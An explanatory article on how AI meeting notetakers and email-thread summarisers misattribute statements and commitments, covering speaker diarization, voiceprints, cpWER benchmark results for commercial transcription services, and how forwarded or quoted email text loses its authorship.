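# AI meeting and email summaries that misattribute statements, decisions and commitments

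## What AI summaries of meetings and email do, and how they misreport colleagues

An AI summary of a meeting or an email thread is a short account of what several people said or wrote. It lists the topics, decisions and resulting tasks, and identifies, for example, who proposed a change, who objected and who will send the figures by Friday. Most current products use a large language model, a program that learns to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. People read the summaries to remember a call they attended or to learn about one they missed.

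Some of these accounts contain *misattributions*, which assign a statement, decision, commitment or action to a person who did not make or take it. For example, a summary may present an engineer's passing suggestion as her manager's instruction, or attribute a cancellation to the colleague who only passed on the news. Misattribution reduces a summary's *faithfulness*, the degree to which the source supports every claim in it. A summary can get every topic right and still be unfaithful because it attributes a decision to the wrong person.

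### Where people meet them

An *AI notetaker* is software that records or receives a meeting, transcribes it and writes a summary, usually with a list of tasks. Meeting platforms such as Zoom, Google Meet and Microsoft Teams have one built in. Separate services such as Otter.ai and Fireflies can join a call as an extra attendee. When a participant uses their own notetaking device, the others may not know that anyone is recording, the news agency AP (2026) reports. The summary and task list can arrive seconds after an hour-long call. Notetakers can also share more than anyone intended. Legal 500's *Before You Hit "Record"* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which the plaintiff says a notetaker automatically emailed her a link to a transcript that continued after she had left the meeting.

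Mail programs also summarise email threads. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that Microsoft sells to organisations, works in Outlook, Teams, Word and Excel. Its answers can draw on work content that the user has permission to open, according to the UK's Department for Business and Trade in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). One answer may therefore combine information from a call and an email about the same subject. Phones produce the shortest summaries, condensing one or more new messages into a line on the lock screen.

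Estimates of how many people use AI for meetings and email vary with the question asked. In Britain, 32% of workers use AI in their current job, and 44% of those have it transcribe or summarise meetings, or about 14% of all workers, according to YouGov's *One in three workers in Britain say they are using AI*. In the United States, 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year as of August 2026, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Yet in Gallup's 2025 figures, reproduced by the chart site Voronoi, only 12% of employees who used AI named meeting assistants or transcription tools, and 9% named tools for email or communication. The wording probably explains part of the gap with Britain. Gallup asked which types of tool people used, and more than six in ten answered chatbots or virtual assistants, according to Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*. Someone who pastes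 a transcript into a chatbot would count towards YouGov's 44% but could easily be missing from Gallup's 12%.

More people attend meetings with an AI notetaker than run one themselves, since one participant's tool covers everyone present. The broadcaster KEYT reports that in a July 2026 poll of 500 employed US adults, 33.4% said a notetaker had been in their work meetings, and another 22.4% could not say whether anyone had recorded them. The figures are rough because the sample is small and a law firm commissioned the poll.

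When organisations give staff an AI assistant, summaries are among the first things people try. The Department for Business and Trade gave out 1,000 Copilot licences in late 2024 and asked the holders to keep a diary for a week. The 300 usable diaries recorded 1,424 uses. Transcribing or summarising a meeting came first with 234, and summarising written communication such as email came third with 153. In the Australian government's Copilot trial, senior staff used meeting summaries more than other grades did, according to its *Evaluation findings*.

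### From a recording or a thread to a summary

To summarize a meeting, software first uses speech recognition to turn the audio into words. *Speaker diarization* then splits the recording into stretches of speech and groups those that come from the same voice, without naming anyone. Many notetakers do this by computing an acoustic signature for each voice, AP reports, and the transcript at this point has labels such as "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2". *Speaker identification* then matches each group to a named person. Finally, a language model writes the summary and lists the *action items*, which are tasks that usually have a date and an *assignee*, the person the summary names as responsible.

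A model that works from the transcript alone cannot check the speaker labels against the voices. Asthana, Hilleli and colleagues (2025), who built and tested a recap system at Microsoft, note in *Summaries, Highlights, and Action Items* that speech recognition errors can leave several speakers undetected, which complicates the action items in particular.

Their system presented meetings in two ways, which shows how much choice there is in the last steps. For the "highlights" view, one model processed each utterance (a stretch of speech without a pause) with its surrounding context, up to 106 tokens (whole words or pieces of words). It classified the utterance as a key point or an action item. A second model then rewrote the selected utterance and its context as a sentence or two. The other view divided the whole meeting into chapters by topic, with summaries under each chapter and the raw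 transcript underneath.

The reason for splitting up a conversation this way is that even the most advanced language models of the time could invent content when they processed a large piece of dialogue at once, according to evidence cited by Asthana and colleagues. But a window of 106 tokens holds well under a minute of talk, and people in loosely structured meetings do return to earlier topics. If someone makes an offer at the start of a call and withdraws it twenty minutes later, the withdrawal falls outside the window that contains the offer.

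Email needs no voice matching, because every message arrives with a sender's name, but the sender may not have written every sentence in the message. *Quoted text* is text from an earlier message that a mail program or sender copies into a reply or a forwarded message, so the last message in a long thread may contain the words of six people under one person's name. Software has to separate the new text from the old and attribute each old passage to its author. A model then writes the summary, followed by the action items, much as it does for a meeting.

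### A constructed example

The following case is constructed; the people and their words are invented.

Priya chairs a call with Tom, Lena and Marcus. Tom says, "I could look at the migration next week, if Lena's happy with that." Lena says, "I'd rather wait for legal." Marcus says, "Ana told me she might cancel Thursday's demo." Ana is not on the call. Later she emails Tom, "I'm cancelling Thursday's demo", and Tom forwards her message to Priya with "FYI" typed above it.

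The call summary reads, "Tom will do the migration next week with Lena's agreement; Marcus is cancelling the demo." The email summary reads, "Tom cancelled Thursday's demo."

Nobody on that call made a commitment. Tom offered to look at the migration, not to do it, and he hedged the offer twice, with "could" and "if Lena's happy with that". Lena did not agree. Marcus repeated what Ana had told him, and she had only said "might". The email does contain a firm decision, which Ana made.

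A faithful summary of the call could read: "Tom offered to look at the migration next week if Lena agrees; she would rather wait for legal. Ana may cancel Thursday's demo, according to Marcus." That is 26 words, the same as the three original remarks. The false summary is only 15 words because it leaves out the hedges, the objection and any mention of Ana.

### Five faults

Suppose first that the transcript has a *wrong speaker label*. Diarization groups Lena's five words with Marcus's voice, so in the transcript it is Marcus who wants to wait for legal. Lena appears only in Tom's remark about whether she is happy, and even a model that summarised this transcript accurately would leave out her objection or attribute it to Marcus.

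The email equivalent is a *wrong author*. Tom's name is at the top of a forwarded message, and Ana's sentence, "I'm cancelling Thursday's demo," is further down. If the software fails to separate the quoted text, it attributes Ana's sentence to Tom, and Priya reads that Tom cancelled the demo.

An AI summary can name the wrong person even when the transcript is flawless. If Marcus says "she" might cancel the demo, the transcript can correctly label him as the speaker while the summary reads "Marcus is cancelling the demo." The summary has replaced the person he was talking about with Marcus himself. This error is the *wrong person in the summary sentence*, and checking the speaker labels would not find it.

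*Wrong strength* can occur even when every name is correct. "Tom will look at the migration next week" names the right person and the right task, but it is false because Tom said only that he could do it, on a condition. This is misattribution under the definition above, since it assigns Tom a commitment he did not make. If the software then lists action items, it will assign him a task due next week. The same error turned Ana's "might cancel" into "is cancelling".

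The last fault is *merged context*, where a summary combines material from separate statements, topics, messages or meetings into one claim that none of them supports. "Tom will do the migration next week with Lena's agreement" takes the condition from Tom's remark and the person from Lena's, and turns an offer and a refusal to be hurried into a joint decision. Merging can also happen across sources. An assistant with access to both the call and the mailbox might write that Marcus confirmed on the call that Ana was cancelling, when Marcus spoke about the demo and Ana cancelled it, but Marcus never confirmed the cancellation.

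These faults overlap. "Marcus is cancelling the demo" gets both the person and the strength of the statement wrong. The same false words can also have different causes. "With Lena's agreement" might come from a transcript that gave her objection to Marcus, or from a correct transcript whose remarks the model merged. "Tom cancelled Thursday's demo" might appear because the software never separated the quoted text, or because it did and the model still named the sender. Priya cannot tell which from the summary. Anyone trying to fix the product needs to know the cause, because better voice matching won't stop a model from merging correctly labelled remarks.

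### Why a wrong name is not like a misspelt word

If the summary had read "Tom will do the migraton", Priya would have noticed the typo and corrected it without thinking. Nothing looks wrong with "Marcus is cancelling the demo", because the grammar is fine, Marcus was on the call, the demo exists, and somebody did talk about cancelling it. To catch the error, a reader has to have been on the call or find the line in the transcript. If the transcript has the wrong speaker label, only the recording will show who spoke.

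Asthana and colleagues point out that recaps serve people who did not attend a meeting as well as those who did. Some people skip meetings because they expect a recap. Software Finder, a commercial site that compares business software, surveyed 1,000 full-time professionals about AI meeting notes. Tech.co's *Study* reports that 29% said they had skipped a meeting on the assumption that AI would fill the gap, and 48% named inaccuracy or loss of nuance as a drawback. The answers are self-reported, but even a much lower rate of skipping would leave a good number of people relying on a summary they cannot check against memory. Ana was not on the call either, so if she reads that Marcus is cancelling her demo, she may reasonably wonder what was decided without her.

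People who attended a meeting are better placed to check a summary of it, though their advantage may be smaller than they think. Asthana and colleagues describe earlier research by Whittaker and others in which people who skimmed meeting transcripts missed the larger picture and were overconfident about what they remembered.

Users also generally don't rework what they get. US workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with only minor edits, according to Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026). That figure covers ten kinds of work task, not summaries in particular, and light editing may mean that the output was good. The British diaries are more relevant. In 48% of the meeting cases, users spent less time on quality assurance than they would have without Copilot. Of the same respondents, 22% recalled seeing false or misleading information presented as fact at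 some point in the pilot, and 43% recalled none. Those two numbers are hard to apply to errors about people because they cover every use of Copilot, and because someone who believed a false summary saying that Marcus had cancelled the demo would not have counted it as an error.

Human minutes can also be unreliable. In an observed test at the Department for Business and Trade, staff summarised reports with or without Copilot. An assessor who did not know which summaries came from Copilot users scored theirs 4 out of 5 for accuracy, against 2.5 for the others. Only a handful of people took part, and they were summarising documents, where it hardly matters who said what. Even if a colleague takes poor minutes, she was at the meeting, so Priya can ask her what Marcus said.

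## Identifying who spoke in a recorded meeting

Before software can report that Lena wanted to wait for legal, it has to identify her as the speaker. This can be very easy when everyone on a call has their own microphone and the notetaker receives each one separately. But when four people share a laptop in a meeting room, the notetaker receives all their voices in a single audio stream. In *Benchmarking Diarization Models*, Lanzendörfer, Grötschla and colleagues (2025) still describe working out who spoke and when as an unsolved problem.

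### From sound to named turns

A typical diarization system first marks the parts of a recording that contain speech, leaving out silence, typing and slammed doors. It then cuts the speech into short segments, computes an acoustic signature (a list of numbers) from the sound of each one, and groups segments with similar signatures. It usually also has to estimate how many people were talking.

Speech recognition separately produces the words, each with a start and end time. In *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence*, Vishnoi, Khurana and colleagues (2026) assign each word in police body-camera recordings to the diarization speaker segment it overlaps most. Suppose Tom stops talking and Lena says "Yes" between 11.9 and 12.2 seconds. If diarization puts the change of speaker at 12.0 seconds, most of the word falls in Lena's segment, and the rule assigns it to her. If diarization puts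 the change at 12.1 seconds, the rule assigns her "Yes" to Tom.

Vishnoi and colleagues found that removing background noise made voices easier to separate but could make the transcription worse. Their system therefore groups voices using the cleaned audio and transcribes the noisy audio. They tested it on only eight recordings, totaling about half an hour.

The last step matches each group of speech to a person. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (Vispute, Mishra and Saxena, 2026) describes software that does this with *voiceprints*, which are stored acoustic signatures of particular people. The software compares each group with the stored voiceprints and accepts the best match if its confidence score reaches a threshold, which was 50 out of 100 in the paper's tests. If nothing matches, the software creates a new voiceprint from up to 30 seconds of that person's speech, or leaves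 the speaker unknown if there isn't enough usable audio.

A mistake early in this chain affects everything after it. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 systems that nine teams entered in recent competitions and found that miscounting the speakers was especially damaging. One team had tuned its system so closely to four-person dinner parties that it detected too many speakers in two-person interviews.

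### A channel each or one microphone

On a video call, each participant's device sends its own audio. A notetaker with access to those separate channels can label speech by the account it came from, without comparing voices. If two people talk at once, their words are still on different channels. A phone on the table records everyone's voices mixed together, and so does a notetaker that receives the call as a single stream.

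Separate channels identify speakers accurately enough that researchers use them to prepare the correct answers for their tests. For *Indic DiarBench*, Mehendale, Mehndiratta and colleagues (2026) recorded online meetings with a microphone for each person and combined the streams to establish who spoke when. They then mixed the streams into one channel before testing any products. Lanzendörfer and colleagues and Vispute and colleagues also tested single-channel audio, so none of the three teams measured how much separate channels help a notetaker.

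Indirect evidence from the competitions that Cornell and colleagues reviewed suggests that recording each person on a separate channel would help most in a lively group. In one part of the competitions, the organisers let teams use the correct speaker turns instead of working them out. Error rates on the CHiME-6 dinner-party recordings fell noticeably for every system, but for the best systems the difference was much smaller on two-person interviews. A separate channel for each person would supply much the same information as the correct speaker turns.

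But a channel identifies an account, which several people may be sharing. If Tom and Lena join from a meeting room on Tom's laptop, a notetaker that labels speech by channel will put Lena's objection under Tom's name. To avoid this, the software also has to diarize the audio within that channel, which brings back the single-microphone problem for everyone in the room.

### Putting a name to a voice

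A company can ask staff to record voice samples in advance. The software then compares speakers in a meeting with the voiceprints made from those samples, which helps with a weekly team meeting but leaves visitors without names. Software can also create voiceprints during meetings, as in the procedure above. It can then recognise the same person next week, but it cannot determine her name from the voiceprint alone.

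Without voice samples, software can guess names from the attendee list and the conversation. If Priya asks, "Lena, are you happy with that?", the next voice is probably Lena's. That guess is wrong if Marcus answers for her. Tom's remark "if Lena's happy with that" also contains her name, but it doesn't indicate who will speak next. The attendee list narrows the choice, but it may omit someone sitting beside an invited colleague.

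Putting the wrong name on a voice does more damage than mislabeling one remark. If the software puts Lena's name on Marcus's voice, the transcript attributes everything he says in the meeting to her. If it also saves his voiceprint under her name, the mistake can recur in the next meeting.

The matching threshold also involves a trade-off. If it is strict, the software may fail to match Lena to her own voiceprint when she has a cold or changes her headset, and create a second identity for her. If it is loose, the software may accept Priya's voice as Lena's.

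### Before or after transcription

Some systems separate the speakers first, then transcribe each person's speech. Others transcribe the recording first, then sort the words by speaker. Vispute and colleagues point out that the first approach can cut off words at the edges of a segment, while the second requires reconciling two independently produced sets of timings. A single model can also output the words and speaker labels together.

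*Speaker Attributed Automatic Speech Recognition Using Speech Aware LLMs* (Aronowitz, Kons and colleagues at IBM, 2026) compared three approaches to attributing words to speakers. On business meetings recorded with one distant microphone, a system that diarized first (divided the audio by speaker) attributed 23.4% of words to the wrong speaker. A system that aligned words with speakers afterwards misattributed 13.7%, and IBM's own joint model misattributed 7.8%. On broadcast news, their error rates were similar, at 12.7%, 11.5% and 12.2% respectively.

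The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the order, because the systems also differed in their speech recognition and training data. IBM's model had trained on other recordings from the same collection of meetings. The test clips were at most two minutes long, so they could not show whether a system would recognise Lena again after she had been silent for half an hour. A good system can evidently use either order, since the three best systems in the competition on office meetings recorded with several microphones all diarized first, according to Cornell and colleagues.

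### Where speaker labels fail

Researchers often measure these failures with the *diarization error rate*. This is the total time during which software missed speech, marked speech where there was none or chose the wrong speaker, divided by the time people actually spent speaking.

Overlapping speech is hard to attribute because the sound of two people talking at once does not match either voice well. Many services assign exactly one speaker to each word, so their output cannot show that two people were speaking at the same time. Vispute and colleagues tested DiariZen, an open diarization model that can mark simultaneous speakers. It detected 78.5% of the overlapping speech in recordings of office meetings, 53.0% after the researchers added noise, and only 24.5% in recordings of dinner parties.

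Across 22 Indian languages, Mehendale and colleagues found that Sarvam, the most accurate product they tested, made more errors when more speech overlapped. In meetings recorded with close microphones, 24.7% of the Telugu speech overlapped and Sarvam's diarization error rate was 27.7%. In Santali, the figures were 6.5% and 9.7%. The languages also differed in their speakers and amount of training data, so overlap may not explain the whole difference. Even so, people often talk over each other to object or agree, and a summary needs to attribute those remarks correctly.

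Two studies appear to disagree about how much short replies contribute to diarization errors. Mehendale and colleagues attribute much of the poor diarization result of Gemini 3 Pro, Google's general-purpose model, to missed affirmations and interjections. Lanzendörfer and colleagues tested five specialised diarization models and found that segments shorter than half a second accounted for less than 5% of the errors from missed speech. Most of those errors came from inaccurate starts and ends of longer segments, and the average missed stretch lasted about 350 milliseconds.

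The second result offers limited reassurance, partly because diarization error rate weights errors by duration. If Lena approves the migration by saying "Yes, fine" in an hour-long meeting, attributing her words to someone else barely changes the score. A boundary error of 350 milliseconds can also move a "yes" into someone else's turn. Some tests exclude certain short utterances altogether. Aronowitz and colleagues left utterances such as "uh-huh" out of their reference transcripts when another person's speech completely covered them, so a system could miss every one without penalty.

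The software can give two people with similar voices the same label, and noise makes this more likely. Vispute and colleagues found that 13.1% of the speaker labels from Deepgram's Nova-3, a commercial transcription service, covered more than one person's speech in clean office recordings. With added noise, the figure rose to 37.5%. If Lena and the chair share a label, a summary may attribute Lena's objection to the chair.

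The opposite error is to split one person into several speakers. OpenAI's transcription model split 19.7% of speakers within a single clean recording and found the right number of people in only 32.6% of meetings, compared with 72.9% for AssemblyAI's service. If Lena is labelled "Speaker 2" when she agrees and "Speaker 5" when she changes her mind, the transcript appears to show two people disagreeing. A summary may then report her withdrawn agreement as if it still stood.

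Error rates do not always rise with the number of speakers. In the test by Lanzendörfer and colleagues, PyannoteAI, a commercial diarization service, had an error rate of 10.1% with four speakers and 6.6% with five or more. But the recordings of larger groups came from television programmes and press events with little overlapping speech, while the four-person recordings were mostly meetings, where overlap was much more common. The error rate of Sortformer, a model designed for at most four speakers, did rise, reaching 23.9% for the larger groups.

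### Accents and languages

Voice matching is often less accurate for people with accents, although the size of the difference is uncertain. *InterBias-SV* (2026) reports an average *equal error rate* across 12 models of 10.9% for native English and 17.9% for accented English. This is the error rate at the threshold where software rejects the right person as often as it accepts a wrong one. The two groups came from different collections of recordings, so accent may not account for the whole gap. Common methods of compressing phone and internet audio had little effect on the error rate for either group.

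*FROST-EMA* (2025) tested Finnish and Russian speech and found no consistent increase in speaker-recognition errors when people spoke their second language. The equal error rate for women fell from 5.17% in their first language to 3.33% in their second, while for men it rose from 3.33% to 4.27%. Imitating a foreign accent raised the rate slightly for both groups.

Those figures concern matching a voice to a person. For diarization, *Domain-Aware Speaker Diarization On African-Accented English* (Okocha, Ezema and Grant, 2025) reports tests of eight systems on two-person conversations. The average error rate was 15.18% for general conversations and 33.38% for role-played medical consultations. Turns lasted an average of 3.3 seconds in the consultations and 30.7 seconds in the general conversations. Overlapping speech was below 1% in both, so short turns seem a more plausible reason for the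 difference than overlap. The study had no matching set of speakers with other accents, so it cannot show how much of the error African accents caused.

Training on African-accented speech cut one system's error from 21.30% to 10.65%. The reported error fell by almost exactly half in both kinds of conversation, a surprisingly uniform result that would be worth trying to replicate. Consultations remained the harder of the two after the extra training.

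Results also vary by language. Lanzendörfer and colleagues reported that PyannoteAI's diarization error rate was 6.6% for English, 13.8% for Japanese and 14.3% for Spanish. They attribute weaker results in some languages mainly to a lack of labelled training data. But the Japanese and Spanish recordings were phone calls, while the English ones also included meetings and television.

For the Indian languages, Mehendale and colleagues report error rates from 16.0% for Sarvam to 74.0% for Gemini 3 Pro. Several of them work for Sarvam, and not every product supported all 22 languages. Still, the spread is wide enough that an organisation should test a notetaker on the languages its staff speak before relying on its speaker labels.

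### How cpWER counts a wrong speaker

Diarization error rate measures errors by speaking time and doesn't account for the words. Ordinary *word error rate* is the number of words that software replaced, missed or invented, divided by the number of words people said, regardless of who said them. The concatenated minimum-permutation word error rate, or *cpWER*, accounts for both words and speakers.

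To calculate it, a program joins all the words under each speaker label and pairs each label with one real speaker. It counts the word errors within every pair, then chooses the pairing that gives the fewest errors overall:

cpWER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words in the correct transcript

*Speaker Tracking* (2026) explains that if the numbers of labels and speakers differ, the program adds empty transcripts to the shorter list. It then counts every word under a surplus label as an insertion and every word from a speaker without a label as a deletion.

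In a hypothetical 100-word meeting, Tom says 40 words, Lena 30 and Marcus 30. The software transcribes every word correctly but puts 10 of Lena's words under Tom's label. Lena's transcript is missing 10 words, which count as deletions, and Tom's has 10 extra words, which count as insertions. With no substitutions, the cpWER is (0 + 10 + 10) ÷ 100, or 20%, although the ordinary word error rate is zero.

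Because of this double counting, a cpWER of 20% does not necessarily mean that 20% of the words are wrong, and the rate can exceed 100%. When Cornell and colleagues reassigned every utterance in correct transcripts to a random speaker, the error rate was 114% on tcpWER, a version of the measure that also checks when each word occurred.

The cpWER measure gives every word the same weight. If Lena says "I'll do it" in a 100-word meeting and the software attributes those three words to Tom, the transcript has a cpWER of 6%. If it instead attributes 10 words of Lena's small talk about the weather to Tom, the cpWER is 20%. The first transcript gets the better score even though it assigns Tom a job he never accepted.

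A low cpWER also doesn't show that the names are right. Suppose the software transcribes and separates the voices perfectly but labels Tom as "Lena" and Lena as "Tom" throughout. The program that calculates cpWER matches the label "Lena" to Tom's words and the label "Tom" to Lena's, so the score is zero, even though a reader would attribute each person's statements to the other.

### Results from 129 office meetings

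Vispute and colleagues tested whether services could keep track of people from one meeting to the next. Their 2026 evaluation used 129 office meetings from the NOTSOFAR collection, with 12 speakers and just over 13 hours of recordings. Every system received a single audio channel, and about 30% of the speech overlapped.

The researchers added a stricter version of cpWER that matches identities to speakers once for the whole collection of meetings. Suppose Lena says 30 words in each of two 100-word meetings, and the software calls her Identity 3 on Monday and Identity 9 on Thursday. If all the words and turns are otherwise correct, both meetings have a cpWER of zero. Under the stricter measure, only one of those identities can be Lena. Her 30 words under the other identity count as 30 deletions and 30 insertions, for 60 errors in 200 words, or 30%.

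The table gives the results for five commercial services on the original office recordings, without added noise.

| Service | cpWER | cpWER with one identity map | Identities created for 12 people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ElevenLabs | 33.57% | 36.13% | 14–16 |
| AssemblyAI | 37.24% | 48.26% | 14 |
| PyannoteAI | 39.51% | 44.80% | 75 |
| OpenAI | 47.22% | 61.09% | 71 |
| Deepgram | 55.14% | 58.71% | 26 |

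The number of identities alone can be misleading. AssemblyAI produced 14, close to the correct 12, but its error rate rose by 11 points when each person had to keep one identity. A system can reach roughly the right total while merging some people and splitting others. The table's count also excludes speech still attributed to an unknown speaker.

Each service supplied a transcript with temporary speaker labels, and the researchers then used PyannoteAI's voiceprints to match speakers across meetings. The 71 identities therefore depend on both OpenAI's labels and the researchers' chosen matching step, and do not show how many people an OpenAI customer would see in a finished notetaker.

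The authors also have a stake in the outcome, because they did the work at Foyer and entered their own system, ThyVoice. It scored 34.89% on the stricter measure, beating ElevenLabs' average of 36.13%. But ElevenLabs' three runs ranged from 34.61% to 37.57%, so one of them beat ThyVoice. ThyVoice also used a version of DiariZen trained on NOTSOFAR data. The evidence that ThyVoice outperforms ElevenLabs on these recordings is weak.

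The difference was larger on the CHiME-6 dinner party recordings. The researchers cut two long recordings into pieces of about five minutes and tested whether each system could recognise the same people from piece to piece. Under the single identity map, ElevenLabs' error rate rose from 44.25% to 74.22%, while ThyVoice's rose from 53.76% to 55.24%. The ElevenLabs combination produced 27 identities for the eight people at the two parties.

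All these rates count both misheard and misattributed words. *SoulX-Transcriber* (2026) estimates the error due to misattribution by subtracting ordinary word error rate from cpWER, and calls the difference the speaker attribution gap. On the office meetings, ElevenLabs had a gap of 3.2 points (33.57% minus 30.37%). Deepgram had almost the same word error rate, 31.68%, but a gap of 23.5 points. Most of ElevenLabs' measured error therefore came from misheard words, while speaker labels added far more to Deepgram's. The estimate is rough because ordinary word error rate can also penalise a transcript for putting simultaneous remarks in a different order.

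The evaluation also shows that overlapping speech can lead a system to misidentify a person in later meetings. On 20 of the office meetings, Vispute and colleagues changed how ThyVoice handled overlaps. When it transcribed the mixed speech but left it out of voice matching, cpWER was 42.53% and the stricter rate was 41.42%. When it also used the mixed speech for voice matching, cpWER barely changed, at 42.86%, but the stricter rate rose to 67.76%. Separating the overlapping voices first gave the best results, 34.39% and 32.73% respectively.

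Vispute and colleagues did not measure how these errors affected summaries, or whether they led to action items being assigned to the wrong person. Cornell and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash summarize transcripts of NOTSOFAR meetings from different systems, told it to preserve who said what, and had another language model score the summaries. The scores were similar even though the transcripts' error rates ranged from about 11% to 70%.

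High scores don't necessarily mean that the summaries named the right people. The researchers also tested transcripts with random speaker labels and transcripts with half the words missing. They report that scores dropped appreciably only when words were missing, including in a version that also had random speaker labels. If summaries based on random speaker labels can score well, the score is a poor test of whether a summary attributes a promise to the right person.

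## Identifying who wrote what in an email thread

An email can contain text written by people other than its named sender, so software has to work out who wrote each passage from the message's technical fields, marks in the text and, where available, earlier emails.

### What the software receives

*RFC 5322* (Resnick, 2008) defines the standard format of an email, which has a header and a body. The header contains labelled fields such as "From", "To", "Date" and "Subject", and the body is the text below them. "From" identifies the author, and "Sender" identifies whoever sent the message, if that was someone else. When a secretary sends an email for her manager, the manager's address belongs in "From" and hers in "Sender".

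Shared mailboxes make it harder to tell who wrote an email. Microsoft's documentation for programs that read Outlook mail defines "from" as the owner of the mailbox that a message came from, and "sender" as the account used to send it. If Lena answers customers from the support team's address, the header may contain only the team's name, leaving her typed signature as the only evidence that she wrote the message.

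The header also doesn't describe what is in the body. Besides the sender's new text and signature, the body can contain quoted replies, a forwarded message with a copy of its own header, and answers typed between quoted lines. Forwarding matters most here because Resnick treats a forwarded email as "an entirely new message from the forwarder". When Tom forwards Ana's email, the "From" field therefore correctly shows his name, and Ana's name appears only as text in the body.

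The standard has an operation called *resending*, which would have kept Ana's name in "From" and put Tom's in a separate "Resent-From" field. If Tom had used it, Priya would have received the email as a message from Ana, but he clicked "forward", as most people would.

Emails can contain more quoted text than new text. In *Multilingual Email Zoning*, Jardim, Rei and Almeida (2021) labelled every line of 625 mailing-list emails in Portuguese, Spanish and French. Depending on the language, quoted text made up 46% to 59% of the lines, and newly written paragraphs made up 16% to 28%. Office mail may contain less quotation. In a sample of emails from the energy company Enron, there was more new text than quoted text.

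### How programs mark quoted text, and how the marks disappear

The oldest convention for quoting email puts an angle bracket at the start of every quoted line, and two brackets for a quotation inside a quotation. The email program usually adds an introduction above the quoted lines, such as "On Tuesday, Ana wrote:". Programs that format mail in HTML, the language of web pages, can put the quotation in its own block, which appears as indented text or text beside a vertical line. When someone forwards a message, the program typically copies the original "From", date, "To" and "Subject" lines into the body.

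Repke and Krestel (2018) point out in *Bringing Back Structure to Free Text Email Conversations with Recurrent Neural Networks* that these copied headers follow no standard format. Their example email quotes two messages, one with a header that starts with "From:" and a name, and the other with a header that gives the date first and then a "Sent by:" line. The labels also change with the language of the mail program, so a rule that looks for the English word "From" will miss many headers.

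The marks that show who wrote what can disappear at several points. Software may convert an HTML email to plain text before passing it to a language model. If the conversion removes the block around a quotation but keeps the words, old and new text run together. Colour is lost too, so a note such as "my answers in red below" no longer helps identify the answers. Another program may split a long "On Tuesday, Ana wrote:" line in two, and a rule that expects it on one line then fails to recognise it. People also delete copied headers to tidy up a message.

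Mail programs such as Outlook and Gmail try to hide quoted text by matching it with earlier emails, using the subject and sender. Repke and Krestel note that this fails if somebody has edited the subject or the quotation. An edited quotation may also no longer contain what its author wrote, so the software should use the original email if it is available.

### Tom's forward, step by step

In the constructed example from the start, Ana emails Tom about the demo and Tom forwards her message to Priya. With invented times added, Priya receives this:

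```
From: Tom
To: Priya
Date: Wednesday, 09:02
Subject: Fwd: Thursday's demo

FYI

---------- Forwarded message ----------
From: Ana
Date: Tuesday, 16:40
To: Tom
Subject: Thursday's demo

I'm cancelling Thursday's demo.
```

A safe procedure begins by rebuilding the thread. Under Resnick's email standard, each message should have a unique identifier, the "Message-ID". A reply's "In-Reply-To" field contains the identifier of the message it answers, and its "References" field lists the earlier messages in the conversation. If Lena answers Priya and Marcus answers Lena, Marcus's email identifies Lena's as its parent and lists both earlier messages, so software can trace the thread back to Priya's.

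Some mail services also supply an identifier for the whole thread. For those that don't, EmailEngine's *Email Threading*, the documentation for a product that connects software to mailboxes, recommends using the fields above. These methods help little with Tom's forward, because Ana wrote only to Tom. Her original is not in Priya's mailbox, so the thread there consists of one message.

The software next separates new text from old. *A New Email Retrieval Ranking Approach* (2010) describes this as splitting an email's body into a main part and a set of quotations, then removing quotation marks and copied headers from each. One sample email becomes three documents, and Tom's email becomes two, "FYI" and "I'm cancelling Thursday's demo."

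The software then has to assign each piece an author and a date. "FYI" gets Tom and Wednesday, 09:02, from the real header. The other piece gets Ana and Tuesday, 16:40, from the copied header, so the software has to read that header before discarding it. Labeling the sentence with Ana's name makes it clear that "I" refers to her.

The software should then remove duplicates. If Ana had also copied Priya into her original message, Priya's mailbox would contain the sentence twice. The software should keep the original and record that Tom forwarded it, so that it doesn't count one cancellation as two.

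Removing quoted copies matters more in long threads. If six people write one message each and every reply quotes everything before it, the software receives 21 passages, 15 of which are copies. It should compare authors and times as well as words before it removes anything. Otherwise, when Lena and Marcus both reply "Agreed", it could delete one of their replies as a duplicate.

A faithful summary would then read, "Ana is cancelling Thursday's demo, according to an email that Tom forwarded."

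In the careless version, the software takes Tom's name from the real header, converts the body to plain text and strips out everything that looks like a header, including the line with Ana's name. The language model receives "Tom: FYI I'm cancelling Thursday's demo." It writes "Tom cancelled Thursday's demo", which is a reasonable summary of that text. A better model would probably make the same mistake, because the text no longer contains Ana's name.

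Deleting all quoted text avoids this mistake but causes another. Microsoft's mail system gives programs a "uniqueBody" field, which contains only the part of the body that is unique to the current message. This works for an ordinary reply when the earlier messages are elsewhere in the mailbox. But if a program similarly cut the forwarded text from Tom's email, only "FYI" would be left to summarize, and Priya might turn up for the demo.

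If the copied header is lost, software can sometimes identify the author by finding the original email in another mailbox. According to Repke and Krestel, Jamison and Gurevych rebuilt threads almost perfectly by matching overlapping text across the Enron collection, but they tested only 20 threads. An assistant limited to Priya's mail could not do this, because only Ana and Tom have Ana's original email.

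### "Agreed" to one of two proposals

The procedure has one more step, which Tom's forward does not need. When someone types an answer between quoted lines, the software has to preserve the link between the answer and the text it answers. Suppose that Priya emails Marcus two proposals and he replies inside her text:

```
> 1. Move the migration to 14 May.
Agreed.
> 2. Drop the Friday status call.
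```

Marcus has agreed to the new date but not answered the second proposal. If the conversion to plain text removes the brackets, all three lines appear to be his, and a summary could report that he wants to drop the Friday call.

Software can also get this wrong after identifying every quoted line correctly. If it separates the new text from the quoted text, the model receives "Agreed" in one place and both proposals in another, and may well report that Marcus agreed to both. Only the position of his answer showed which proposal he meant, and that information was lost when the text was separated. Storing "Agreed" together with proposal 1 would prevent the error.

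Repke and Krestel treat quoted lines and the answers between them as a single block. They argue that such replies appear mainly in older styles of email, where angle brackets mark the quoted lines and make sophisticated processing unnecessary. This is reasonable as long as the brackets survive, but people also answer inside quotations in email programs that don't use brackets.

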